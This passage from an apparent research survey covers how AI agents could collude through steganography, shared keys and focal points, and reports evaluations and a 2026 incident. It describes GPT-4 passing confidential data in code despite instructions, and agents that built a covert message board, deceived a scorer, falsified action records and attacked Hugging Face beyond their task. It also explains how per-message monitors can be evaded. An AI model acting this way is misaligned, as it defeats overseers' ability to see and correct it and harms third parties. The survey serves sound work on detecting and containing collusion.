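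If the sender's estimate of the cover distribution is slightly wrong, its messages follow that estimate instead of the true distribution. The monitor can then accumulate evidence, as it did with the replies that began with "We" too often. But the monitor also needs to know the cover distribution, and often knows it less precisely than the sender does. The procurement platform's operator can't see the agents' private prompts, so it can't calculate what each agent would normally write. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that normal content changes over time and with outside events, which makes anomalies harder to recognise.

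Perfect security is sometimes possible without knowing the exact distribution of the cover text. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) achieved it for sources in which each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones, and the sender needs to know only that number. The hidden bits per symbol approach the source's entropy as the blocks of cover text grow longer. This probably helps little with language models, whose next token can depend on thousands of earlier ones. Ryabko and Ryabko also proved that some assumption about the source is unavoidable, because for certain sources any system whose hidden text grows in proportion to the cover text must be exponentially complex.

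The computational methods need only samples, but Hopper and colleagues call the sampler the weakest point of their constructions. It must return to the same point in a conversation and draw several independent continuations, which they doubted human senders could do. A person who has just written one reply can't write a second as if the first had never existed, and a real warden could exploit the difference. A language model comes close to meeting the requirement, because software can run it again from the same text.

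**Reproducible probabilities.** In the toy example, the receiver has the same table as the sender. With a language model, the receiver usually has to recompute the sender's probabilities at every token. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) still assumes that both sides can access the full distribution. In practice, the two sides' probabilities almost always differ slightly, according to *STEALTH* (2026). In many schemes, a difference in the last few bits of one probability can make the rest of the message unreadable. *STEALTH* presents a provably secure method that tolerates these mismatches, so this obstacle is weaker than it was.

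Competing suppliers' agents face a greater difficulty, because neither sees the other's prompt. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) presents a method that avoids this, in which the receiver needs the key and the text but neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. The method guarantees that the message is undetectable only to observers with limited computing power, and only if the text contains enough entropy. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has no entropy, so it can't hide a message undetectably. In practice, a text can also carry far fewer hidden bits than the theoretical maximum. In Zamir's main example, about 150 words of an email to a professor carry ten hidden bits, enough for two initials. At that rate, a 30-bit price floor would take about 450 words.

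Without the shared key bit, the toy method becomes detectable if the payload is predictable. If M is 0 nine times in ten and the agent uses it directly in place of X, reply a appears 90% of the time instead of 50%. Encryption prevents this by making every value of X equally likely.

Reusing a key causes a subtler failure. Suppose the agents use the same key bit for twenty messages and M is 0 each time. X then never changes, so the sender gives reply a all twenty times or not at all. Each message on its own still has the right probabilities, but a monitor that looks at the whole log will notice the repetition. This is a second reason never to reuse a one-time pad. The agents can instead stretch a short key with a pseudorandom generator, but they are then secure only against monitors with bounded computing power. How two models could come to share a key is a separate problem.

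**An unaltered message.** Cachin's model assumes a monitor that only reads messages. Von Ahn and Hopper likewise considered a warden who tries to detect hidden messages but not to disrupt them. *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* (Backes and Cachin, 2005) later defined security against wardens who intervene. Zamir acknowledges that edits to the text can defeat the method. Hopper and colleagues built methods that survive limited changes, but they had to assume a bound on the warden's power. A warden who replaces every message with a new draw from the same distribution destroys any payload without having to detect it.

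## Common knowledge: what two models must share, and how they come to share it

A code that hides a message from the monitor also hides it from any receiver that doesn't know the code. Two agents therefore have to settle on a code without discussing it in words that the monitor would read. Motwani and colleagues start from the ideal case, in which the code is common knowledge between the agents, and add that approximate common knowledge may be enough in practice. How close the approximation must be matters a great deal, because very few pairs of agents could meet the ideal.

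### From mutual to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange the knowledge of a group in levels. A fact φ is mutual knowledge, written Eφ, if everyone in the group knows it. One level up, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge includes every level:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end

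A single level of knowledge about what the other knows can make a difference. Suppose Alice and Bob are children with muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. If their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, they always answer no. But if he first announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, they answer no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. Both already knew what their father announced, but by hearing it together, each learned that the other knew it too. They would not have learned this if he had whispered it to each of them separately.

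In the coordinated-attack problem, no finite number of levels of knowledge is enough to coordinate an attack. Two generals are on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. The enemy may capture the messenger, so A will not attack without an acknowledgement from B. B knows this, so B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge.

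Halpern and Moses prove by induction that the generals can never attack. If no messages are delivered, B does not know about the plan. Now suppose k messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The generals must attack together or not at all, so the other general has to attack even if that message is lost. But then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

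Halpern and Moses go further and show that practical computer networks cannot attain common knowledge at all, because they cannot guarantee simultaneous action. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) responds by revising the definition so that many arguments that rely on common knowledge still work in such settings.

Motwani and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that their agents share logs in which each message reaches every member at once. Halpern and Moses point out that when processors base their knowledge on a common memory, all the levels of knowledge collapse into one, and whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. Two agents could therefore make a codebook common knowledge by posting it in their log. But the monitor reads the log and would have the codebook too, so the agents still lack a way to share something with each other alone.

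### Whether the agents need every level

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a very large number of levels of mutual knowledge can be very different from common knowledge. Two players want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers then automatically confirm the news back and forth until the network loses a message. Even after a great many confirmations, the players keep to the safe action, though both would gain by switching.

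*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows why, using an example with a similar structure that can be restated in terms of messages. There is a 10% chance that Alice has no news for Bob. Otherwise she writes to him, the computers confirm each message that arrives, and the network loses each message with probability 0.1. Her message is lost with probability 0.1, and it arrives but the confirmation is lost with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she hears nothing back, she therefore puts the chance that Bob never heard from her at 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. The same calculation applies at every later stage, so whoever is waiting always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other lacks the latest message.

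In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed common p-belief, a weaker notion than common knowledge that replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common p-belief if both agents believe it with at least that probability, both believe with at least that probability that they both do, and so on. A simpler test avoids this endless list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, both agents believe with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, both agents believe the fact with probability at least p.

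Suppose someone sends the same codebook to two agents at once, and each copy has a 95% chance of arriving. An agent that receives its copy believes with 95% probability that the other has one too. If both copies arrive, the codebook is common 0.95-belief without any confirmation. In Morris's example, by contrast, Alice's news never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many confirmations arrive. The confirmations do harm here, because if the agents exchanged no messages and knew only that Alice had a 90% chance of having news, the news would be common 0.9-belief.

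*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion about Rubinstein's game. When a mediator informs both players in the same way and messages rarely fail, the players can coordinate even though the facts are at most mutual knowledge. How the players receive the information therefore matters more than how many levels of knowledge they have.

How large p has to be depends on what a failed attempt costs. In the earlier payoff example, collusion raised each agent's reward by 4. If using the code alone costs c, an agent gains on average from trying it when 4p > c(1 − p), or

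p > c / (4 + c)

If c is 6, the agent needs to be at least 60% confident that the other will use the code. If c is 1, 20% is enough.

Secret collusion therefore needs much less than the generals' attack, and it does not require common knowledge in the strict sense. A general who attacks alone loses the battle, but an agent whose hidden message goes unread usually loses very little, because the message still does its ordinary job. The agents also don't have to act simultaneously, since the receiver can decode a message from the log later. Morris's example is no longer a problem either when p can be below one half. With a 10% loss rate, whenever Alice has news, it is common p-belief for every p up to about 0.47.

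### Prompts, weights and identical copies

Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's knowledge into local and global knowledge. Local knowledge is in the model's input, which includes its instructions and the conversation so far. Global knowledge is in its weights. Two copies of a model have the same global knowledge, including whatever they learned about steganography in training, and they favour the same words when several would do equally well. If they also have the same input, they compute nearly the same probabilities for the next token, which many of the methods in the previous section require. Models with a common base can also pass hidden traits to each other through training data.

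Two suppliers on the procurement platform may well rent the same model, so that their agents share weights but not prompts. That alone doesn't make their shared habits common knowledge. Halpern and Moses count an agent as knowing a fact only if the fact holds in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from its own. An agent that cannot tell whether its competitor runs on the same model does not know that they share habits, even if they do. It could still consider this highly probable, particularly in a market with few models, and as shown above that may be enough.

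The following table shows what Motwani and colleagues think the sender and receiver must share for each of the three families of steganography.

| Shared item | Changing an existing text | Computational security | Information-theoretic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbols that carry the message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to encode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to decode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling temperature | No | Yes | Yes |
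| Public keys, or a generator of pseudorandom numbers | No | Yes | No |
| A one-time pad | No | No | Yes |

The first three rows define the code, and every family needs them. The table includes temperature because it changes the probabilities that a receiver has to recompute. But some computationally secure methods don't need it, such as Zamir's, in which the receiver needs only the key and the text. The table therefore describes typical methods better than the minimum requirements.

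By Kerckhoffs's principle, the agents have to hide only the secret key from the monitor. They can get most of the list from public sources, but they have to get the key from a source the monitor can't observe.

### Shared knowledge given in advance

The simplest way for agents to share a key is to have it from the start. Most of the cryptographic results assume this, as does the usual version of the prisoners' problem.

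Halpern and Moses relate this to two sources of common knowledge that Clark and Marshall described in 1981. One is membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means and know that other drivers do too. The other is witnessing an event together, as when the father makes his announcement. For computers, membership corresponds to information they are given before they join the system. For language models, this would be the training data and the prompt.

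On the procurement platform, a secret key in both prompts would mean that someone with access to both suppliers had put it there, so there would already be human collusion or a security breach. Agents that work for the same company can come to share a key much more easily. They often start with the same instructions and documents, and any private text that both can see could serve as shared knowledge, even if nobody intended it to. The company can at least read those documents, but finding out what two models share in their weights is harder because, as Motwani and colleagues note, facts are not explicit in the weights and a model can sometimes infer things that were not explicit in its training data.

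### Shared knowledge guessed through focal points

Agents that were never given a code may still guess the same one by choosing a focal point, an answer that stands out. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people do this. When he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with no prior arrangement, many chose Grand Central Station at noon.

Motwani and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could find focal points with a copy of itself. The two copies chose the same integer about 50% of the time and the same simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time. Agreement fell to 16% for complex schemes and 22% for schemes written as Python code. GPT-4 is now very old, so these figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

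A monitor can also exploit agreement between copies. If each copy draws independently from the same probabilities, the chance that two of them agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the integers, 50% agreement means that the most popular answer had a probability between 50% and 71%. A monitor that can run the same model with the same prompt can therefore match the sender's choice at least as often as the receiver does, by guessing the most popular answer. So a focal point can give two agents a shared method but not a strong secret key, which has to be unpredictable, unless their prompts contain something that the monitor has not seen.

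Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the problem of building a hidden channel from that of agreeing on one. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 coding tools and asked it to build a channel, it succeeded in nearly every setting, though they ran few trials. They concluded that coordination has replaced skill as the main obstacle for models with tools.

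To measure coordination, they asked many separate copies of a model to plan a hidden channel to a partner they could not consult, and to specify every detail. They then calculated the coordination index, which is the chance that two plans picked at random from the sample make the same choice:

CI = Σ m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of plans and m is the number that made a particular choice. Suppose that out of ten plans, six choose one scheme, three choose another and one chooses a third. Then

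CI = (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4

Squaring the shares and adding them instead would give 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is too high because it counts matches between a plan and itself.

Rippin and colleagues applied the index at three levels: the choice of scheme, the average agreement on individual settings, and agreement on everything needed to decode. They approximated the third by multiplying the agreement rates for the scheme and each setting. If agents agree on the scheme with probability 0.4 and on each of four settings with probability 0.5, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.025. If there is any setting on which no two plans agree, the estimate is zero.

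They collected 100 plans per model in each of eight settings. In four of these, the scheme had to be undetectable by any efficient test. The settings also varied in whether the agents shared a secret key or had access to public keys, and in whether the prompt spelled out what was common knowledge. Agents often converged on the same broad family of schemes, and more capable models generally agreed more. Haiku, a small model, also agreed surprisingly often, probably because it knew fewer schemes to choose from. But agents never agreed completely in any setting that required an undetectable scheme, and they did so in only some of the easier settings.

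Stating the common knowledge in the prompt did not help. The share of plans that would have worked if the partner had chosen the same plan was slightly higher when the prompt told an agent only what it had, and not what the other agent knew. This is another sign that agents do not coordinate by reasoning through the levels of knowledge.

A larger sample could contain some matches where this one had none, as Rippin and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying the rates can also understate agreement when choices are correlated. If half the agents copied all their settings from one paper and half from another, two agents would match completely about half the time, but multiplying four rates of 0.5 gives only 6%. The agents in the coordination tests had no tools, so they could not look up a standard implementation and copy its defaults. All the models came from Anthropic. The index measures success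 at the first attempt, while agents in a long-running system get many attempts.

Rippin and colleagues suggest that an operator could make focal points less obvious by filling the agents' shared sources with many similar schemes. They estimate that making the chance of agreement negligible would take an exponential number of schemes, so the approach is probably impractical as a complete defence.

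### Shared knowledge learned through repeated contact

Agents that meet repeatedly can guess wrong at first and still agree on a scheme. In *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, Ding, Engels and Yang had Gemini 2 and Llama 3 models work out how to encrypt and decrypt messages over many rounds. The models settled on a single strategy and succeeded more than 90% of the time after 20 rounds. Small neural networks, by contrast, were hard to train to use one-time pads.

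Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, gave their agents much less to work with. The sender saw one of four private values, was told to keep it confidential, and chose one of four summaries of the same public report, which stated the same facts in different words. The receiver then guessed the value, and both agents learned only whether the guess was right. They had no codebook, their weights did not change, and the receiver never saw the true value. After 24 rounds, six of nine pairings of models beat chance. Pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified the value 95% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

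A code that matches four values one-to-one with four summaries is quick to learn, but even an ideal receiver would need at least five rounds to be sure of identifying an arbitrary one. There are 24 possible codes, and each round's feedback has only two possible outcomes, so four rounds can distinguish at most 16 of them.

In the second experiment, the sender wrote its own updates on a simulated security incident. It knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential, but the team scored whenever the receiver blocked that connection. A monitor read every update and could reject it. Across ten games of 60 rounds, pairs of Sol agents went from chance to 98.8% accuracy, and the monitor approved all the final updates.

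Dineen and colleagues then tested where the shared knowledge was. They gave the same final updates to a receiver with no memory of earlier rounds, and its accuracy fell to 26%. When it remembered only the latest eight rounds, it was right 95.6% of the time. When they swapped an update for one the sender had written about a different connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests. The code was therefore in the wording and in the receiver's record of what had worked, which is local knowledge in Motwani and colleagues' terms.

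The first experiment suggests how the agents got past the difficulty noted earlier, that neither gains from a code until the other uses it. Even when the researchers erased the sender's memory after every round, it kept using one particular sentence for one of the values. The receiver can learn from a habit like that before the two have agreed on a code. Feedback also helped. When the researchers continued each Sol game from round eight both with and without feedback, the agents that still received it finished about 29 percentage points ahead.

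Focal points, or shared expectations about what each message means, can help the agents understand each other from the start. When the four messages described weather, Sol agents in both roles favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A new receiver identified every value correctly when the sender followed this order, and got every value wrong when the researchers assigned the messages to conflict with it. Feedback had corrected the mistake by round eight. With other messages, such as inspection reports, the agents' shared expectations gave no clear advantage over a simple strategy that started with no expectations and tracked which codes were still possible.

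The result does not hold for every model. When sending to a Sol receiver in the incident task, Terra agents reached 96% while Luna agents stayed near chance, although both belong to the same GPT-5.6 family as Sol. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final updates. Each message also conveys only one of four values, or 2 bits, so sending a 30-bit price floor would take at least 15 messages.

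The monitor was also limited because it judged each update separately, without the history of the game. That history is a weak secret. In the first experiment, the researchers worked out the code from the final messages and their true values, then used it to decode messages from round four more accurately than the receiver had at the time. A monitor that keeps the log and later learns the true values could probably do the same, which would not be possible with a conventional key. Rewriting the updates disrupted codes that had already formed. But when another agent rewrote the updates from the start, all three pairs tested this way still learned to communicate, though less accurately.

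### Shared secrets created in the open

Two parties can also create a shared secret in a conversation that everyone can read. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the standard example in 1976. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a large prime number q and a base g. Alice picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by q. Bob picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of g^b. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again, which gives them both the remainder of g^(ab). With q = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, Alice sends 8, Bob sends 19, and both calculate 2. An eavesdropper sees both numbers sent, but when q is realistically large, there is no known practical way to calculate the shared secret from them on an ordinary computer.

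Two agents that sent such numbers openly would give themselves away. In April 2026, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* that two agents that share no secret can agree on a key, and then hold a hidden conversation, while no efficient observer can distinguish their messages from honest ones. The observer may know both models, the protocol and even the agents' private prompts, but not the random choices the agents make during the conversation. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) lists Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's paper in the proceedings of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

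Their key exchange needs two special properties. Its messages must look like random bits, so that the agents can couple them with ordinary text. It must also tolerate errors, because a predictable reply cannot always carry the bit that the protocol requires. Suppose an agent normally replies "Confirmed" 70% of the time and "Agreed" 30%, and wants to send a random bit, with "Confirmed" standing for 0 and "Agreed" for 1. To keep the usual frequencies, it has to send "Confirmed" for some of the 1s:

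| | Confirmed | Agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The receiver gets the wrong bit 20% of the time. An ordinary key exchange would fail with so many errors.

The theorem requires enough of the messages to have at least a fixed amount of min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely message. In the example this is about 0.51 bits. The messages can be short, and each can depend on everything the agents have written so far. The result also relies, like all key exchange of this kind, on unproven assumptions that certain computations are hard. Once the agents have a key, their hidden conversation can use nearly all the entropy in their messages.

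Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also proved that simpler versions of this kind of key exchange are either impossible or open to efficient attacks. They proved too that no version can withstand a monitor with unlimited computing power that knows everything except the agents' random choices. Those choices are independent at the start, and they remain independent for someone who has read the whole conversation, because each message depends only on its sender's choices and the earlier messages. Anything both agents know at the end must therefore follow from the conversation, so the monitor could work it out too.

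The theorem assumes that the monitor only reads and that both agents follow the same protocol. Agents no longer need to share a secret in advance, but they still need to choose the same method, and the agents that Rippin and colleagues tested failed to do so. A well-known published protocol might eventually become a focal point, particularly if its standard implementation fixes all the settings.

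### What the agents cannot do without

The receiver has to decode in a way that fits how the sender encodes, but agents whose codes match only occasionally can still pass some information. They do not need common knowledge, an explicit agreement or identical settings.

The agents also need some advantage over the monitor, or the monitor could decode whatever the receiver can. This advantage has to be a secret they already share if the monitor has unlimited computing power and knows everything else about them. Against a realistic monitor, a secret given in advance is convenient but not necessary, because the agents can instead use a private key that only the receiver holds, random choices made during the conversation, or a history of successes and failures that the monitor has not kept.

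Models also don't need identical weights to collude, though sharing them makes focal points easier to find and probabilities easier to reproduce. An operator might therefore try to prevent collusion by pairing different models, but the evidence that this works is mixed. When Dineen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 send to Sol in the first experiment, Sol identified the private value well above chance. When Sol sent to Sonnet, accuracy stayed at chance, and Sonnet made the same guess in every final test.

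## What language models have done in tests and in use

Two agents that share a secret and a code still have to write the messages, read them correctly and avoid alerting the monitor. To measure how well language models could do this, Motwani and colleagues built CASE, the Collusion and Steganographic Evaluation framework. Some of its tests use a single model. In others, several models communicate, often while another model oversees them. The framework also includes case studies based on realistic situations.

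### The component skills

The single-model tests cover the separate skills that hidden communication may require. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the six models:

| Skill | Why a hidden channel may need it | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ciphers | To turn a payload into other symbols and back | Correct 92% of the time for Base64, 54% for a Caesar cipher |
| Encryption with a shared key | To make the payload look random | Failed without tools |
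| Sampling its own output | To produce several innocent messages to choose from | Sometimes succeeded |
| Stating its own token probabilities | To know the cover distribution | Sometimes succeeded, in toy settings |
| Building couplings | To carry a payload without changing how often each message appears | Valid up to about 10 values, minimum-entropy up to 2 |
| Predicting a copy's reasoning | To settle on the same code | Sometimes succeeded, in toy settings |
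| Running code | To leave the hard steps to a program | Succeeded at encryption and at minimum-entropy couplings |

Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and a Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Anyone can reverse them, so they don't keep a message secret, but a model that makes mistakes with them will probably make mistakes with more complicated codes too.

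An agent that only alters an existing text needs few of these skills. The computationally secure methods require encryption and self-sampling. The information-theoretic methods require token probabilities, a stored one-time pad and a coupling, and GPT-4 was far from able to use them. A valid coupling is secure even if its entropy is higher than the minimum possible, so GPT-4 could have safely hidden a little information among ten possible messages. However, a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

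In hindsight, the last row of the table is the most important. GPT-4 could not encrypt anything by itself, but this hardly limits an agent that can run an encryption program. In later tests by Rippin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used coding tools to build entire hidden channels.

Scores on ciphers, couplings and simple focal points closely followed the models' general benchmark performance, sometimes with sudden jumps. Developers may therefore improve these skills unintentionally by making better models.

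### Passing one word past an overseer

In the main group test, the sender and receiver had a paragraph that the overseer lacked, and the sender had to use it to pass on one secret word. An attempt counted as a success only if the receiver recovered the word and the overseer did not notice.

| Model | Undetected success |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% |
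| GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |

Motwani and colleagues took this as a sign that progress may favour the colluders, even against an equally capable overseer. The results support this only weakly. The larger Llama model did slightly worse than the smaller one, although at rates this low, a two-point gap could easily be chance unless each model made about 1,400 attempts. The six models differ in training as well as size, and newer models have long since replaced them all.

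Each message carried only about 13 bits if the secret word came from a list of 10,000. Sending a 30-bit price floor would take three such messages, and at GPT-4's success rate all three would succeed less than 2% of the time. The researchers also supplied the shared paragraph. Outside a test, two agents would have to find a private text that both can see and independently decide to use it in the same way.

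The score also combines two kinds of failure, because an attempt fails if the receiver misreads the message or the overseer catches it. If GPT-4's receiver could read every message, the overseer must have caught 74% of them. If it could read only half, the overseer caught 48% of the readable ones. With the payoffs used earlier, and ignoring false alarms, agents gain from hiding messages when the overseer catches them less than two thirds of the time. A 74% catch rate would therefore deter them but a 48% rate would not, so readers can't tell from the 26% score alone whether the overseer was good enough to deter collusion.

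### An agent with inside information

CASE also includes an insider trading study in which one party is a human user. Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies, several instructions not to share it, and a warning that an overseer was reading its output. The user then asked for investment advice about particular companies.

GPT-4 refused to pass on the information unless it shared some knowledge with the user from which they could make a code, and had reason to think that the overseer lacked this knowledge. When both conditions held, it passed on the information in code despite its instructions. The coded message could look innocent if the user suggested a harmless topic, such as the weather.

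GPT-4's behaviour therefore depended on what it expected the overseer to be able to read as well as on the rule against sharing, just as a lower chance of detection makes hiding more attractive in the payoff model. A less worrying explanation of the same evidence is that language models are trained to be helpful, and a user who offers the ingredients of a code is hinting that a coded answer would be welcome. The study shows that GPT-4 would go along with such a hint, but it is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 would propose a code itself. It is also a qualitative case study, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens, and the code was simple enough for a person to decode and for statistical tests to detect.

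### Newer models as senders and receivers

Zolkowski and colleagues tested a later generation of models in 2025. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not hide even short messages without a monitor noticing. They succeeded when they had a scratchpad the monitor did not read and had coordinated on an encoding scheme.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, object that such tests usually record only whether the message arrived. Either the sender or the receiver may have caused a failure, and a success does not show how the sender hid the message. To separate the two roles, they had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answer everyday requests while hiding a private message according to one of six encoding rules. This produced 7,200 texts. A program then tried to reconstruct the message from each text, independently of the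 receiver's answer.

In 168 texts, the sender successfully included the message but the receiver missed it. A test that checked only whether the message arrived would have recorded these simply as failures. In another 706 texts, the program found the message in patterns of word lengths or initial letters that the rules had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, or 28% of all its texts.

Under one rule, which called for binary code, Gemini recovered 331 of the 400 messages it had hidden, but the researchers' original checks found no binary strings in the texts. They recognised the patterns only after examining what the models had written. To check that they were not seeing patterns in noise, they ran the same checks on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches.

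A monitor that knew the official rule would still have looked in the wrong place. The sender and receiver were the same model, and they seem to have filled the gap in the rule in the same way. Other models mostly could not recover the messages. From the same 158 texts that used one of these patterns, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. All three recovered almost every message from texts that contained an ordinary encoded string.

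Claude and GPT also failed for different reasons. On a mixed set of 72 of Gemini's texts, an explanation of how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57, so Claude had failed mainly because it didn't know the convention. The explanation raised GPT's score only from 16 to 30. GPT reconstructed all 72 messages when the researchers gave it the correct symbols, so its difficulty was in extracting them.

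A receiver can also seem to read a message that it has partly guessed. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that one character of the hidden message changed. Gemini still returned the original message 44 times and the new one four times. In one example, the edit turned "me" into "ne", but the receiver returned "me", probably because "me" is the more likely word. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

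These experiments measure how well models write and read hidden messages, not how well they avoid detection. The researchers gave both sides the encoding rule, and no monitor tried to catch them. Some of the texts contained encoded strings that would look out of place to any reader. The models were also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, so the results may understate what the leading models can do.

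### Whether monitoring is still enough

In 2024 Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk, because the models of the time could not use advanced steganography. This conclusion therefore holds only for models without that ability, and they warned that GPT-4's rapid improvement made further testing critical.

It no longer holds for agents with coding tools. Agents also do not always need advanced methods to get past a monitor. Dineen and colleagues' agents learned simple codes by trial and error, and these got past a monitor that judged each message separately. Reading messages one at a time is therefore probably no longer enough.

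Zolkowski et al. and Rippin et al. both found that coordination is still an obstacle for the agents. This helps a monitor, but the obstacle may disappear as the agents improve.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents colluded while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether an agent can break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

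OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same package repository, Artifactory, where they could see traces of each other's activity. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by creating a directory whose name was the request. Other agents found it and replied the same way. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

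Impossible tasks were a major cause. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without breaking in. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to deceive it, although OpenAI's evaluation made no such check. METR found that most of the agents it classified had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer.

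This was collusion by Motwani and colleagues' definition, since the agents coordinated against their designer's rules. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. The collusion was also stable, unlike many human cartels. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

### Hidden or merely unread

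In *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, Santos Paulo (2026) calls the agents' message board secret, and one agent called it a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning. The agents put the board where OpenAI did not expect messages, but did not disguise the messages themselves. The first message on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The "zz" made it easier to find, because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Anyone who opened the list would have seen that the messages were not names of software packages.

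Most of the raw entries were pieces of files in a standard encoding that needs no key. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. Many of the others were incomplete or corrupted. Nineteen agents also posted public keys, but these were for signing messages after cases of mistaken identity. A signature proves who wrote a message but doesn't hide it. OpenAI describes at least one use of encryption, in which an agent encrypted a private archive before uploading it in parts to a public dataset. This concealed the contents but not the upload.

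The closest thing to a hidden channel was probably unintentional. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to lack essential context. METR suggests that the agents may have shared that context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. An agent with the shared knowledge K could learn more from a message than an outsider could. In the earlier notation, I(M;U|K) may have been larger than I(M;U), even if nobody was trying to hide M. But an investigator with enough of the surrounding transcripts could usually work out what such a message meant.

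The agents did develop ways to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Some agents gave malicious changes to Hugging Face's code bland descriptions, such as "isolated diagnostics". These descriptions are closer to steganography, but they disguised an action and contained no hidden message for another agent to decode. METR found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but very little about avoiding detection by people.

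The payoff model helps to explain why the agents did not hide their messages. If nobody reads the channel, open collusion is never penalised, so it has the same payoff as perfectly secret collusion. Plain English also let any agent that came across the board join immediately, whereas a code would have excluded those that did not already know it.

OpenAI had chances to notice what its agents were doing. By its own account, agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, and a team noticed some of this activity around the end of that month. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. Artifactory failed under heavy agent activity on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message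 board. OpenAI began to connect its agents to the attack only after another alert, on 19 July.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these evaluations. If OpenAI is right, the incident supports the 2024 view that monitoring can contain collusion by agents that do not hide it. However, the monitor has to be running and somebody has to act on what it finds, which did not happen in June. OpenAI also found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for using improvised channels, so the agents did not discover the board simply by chance.

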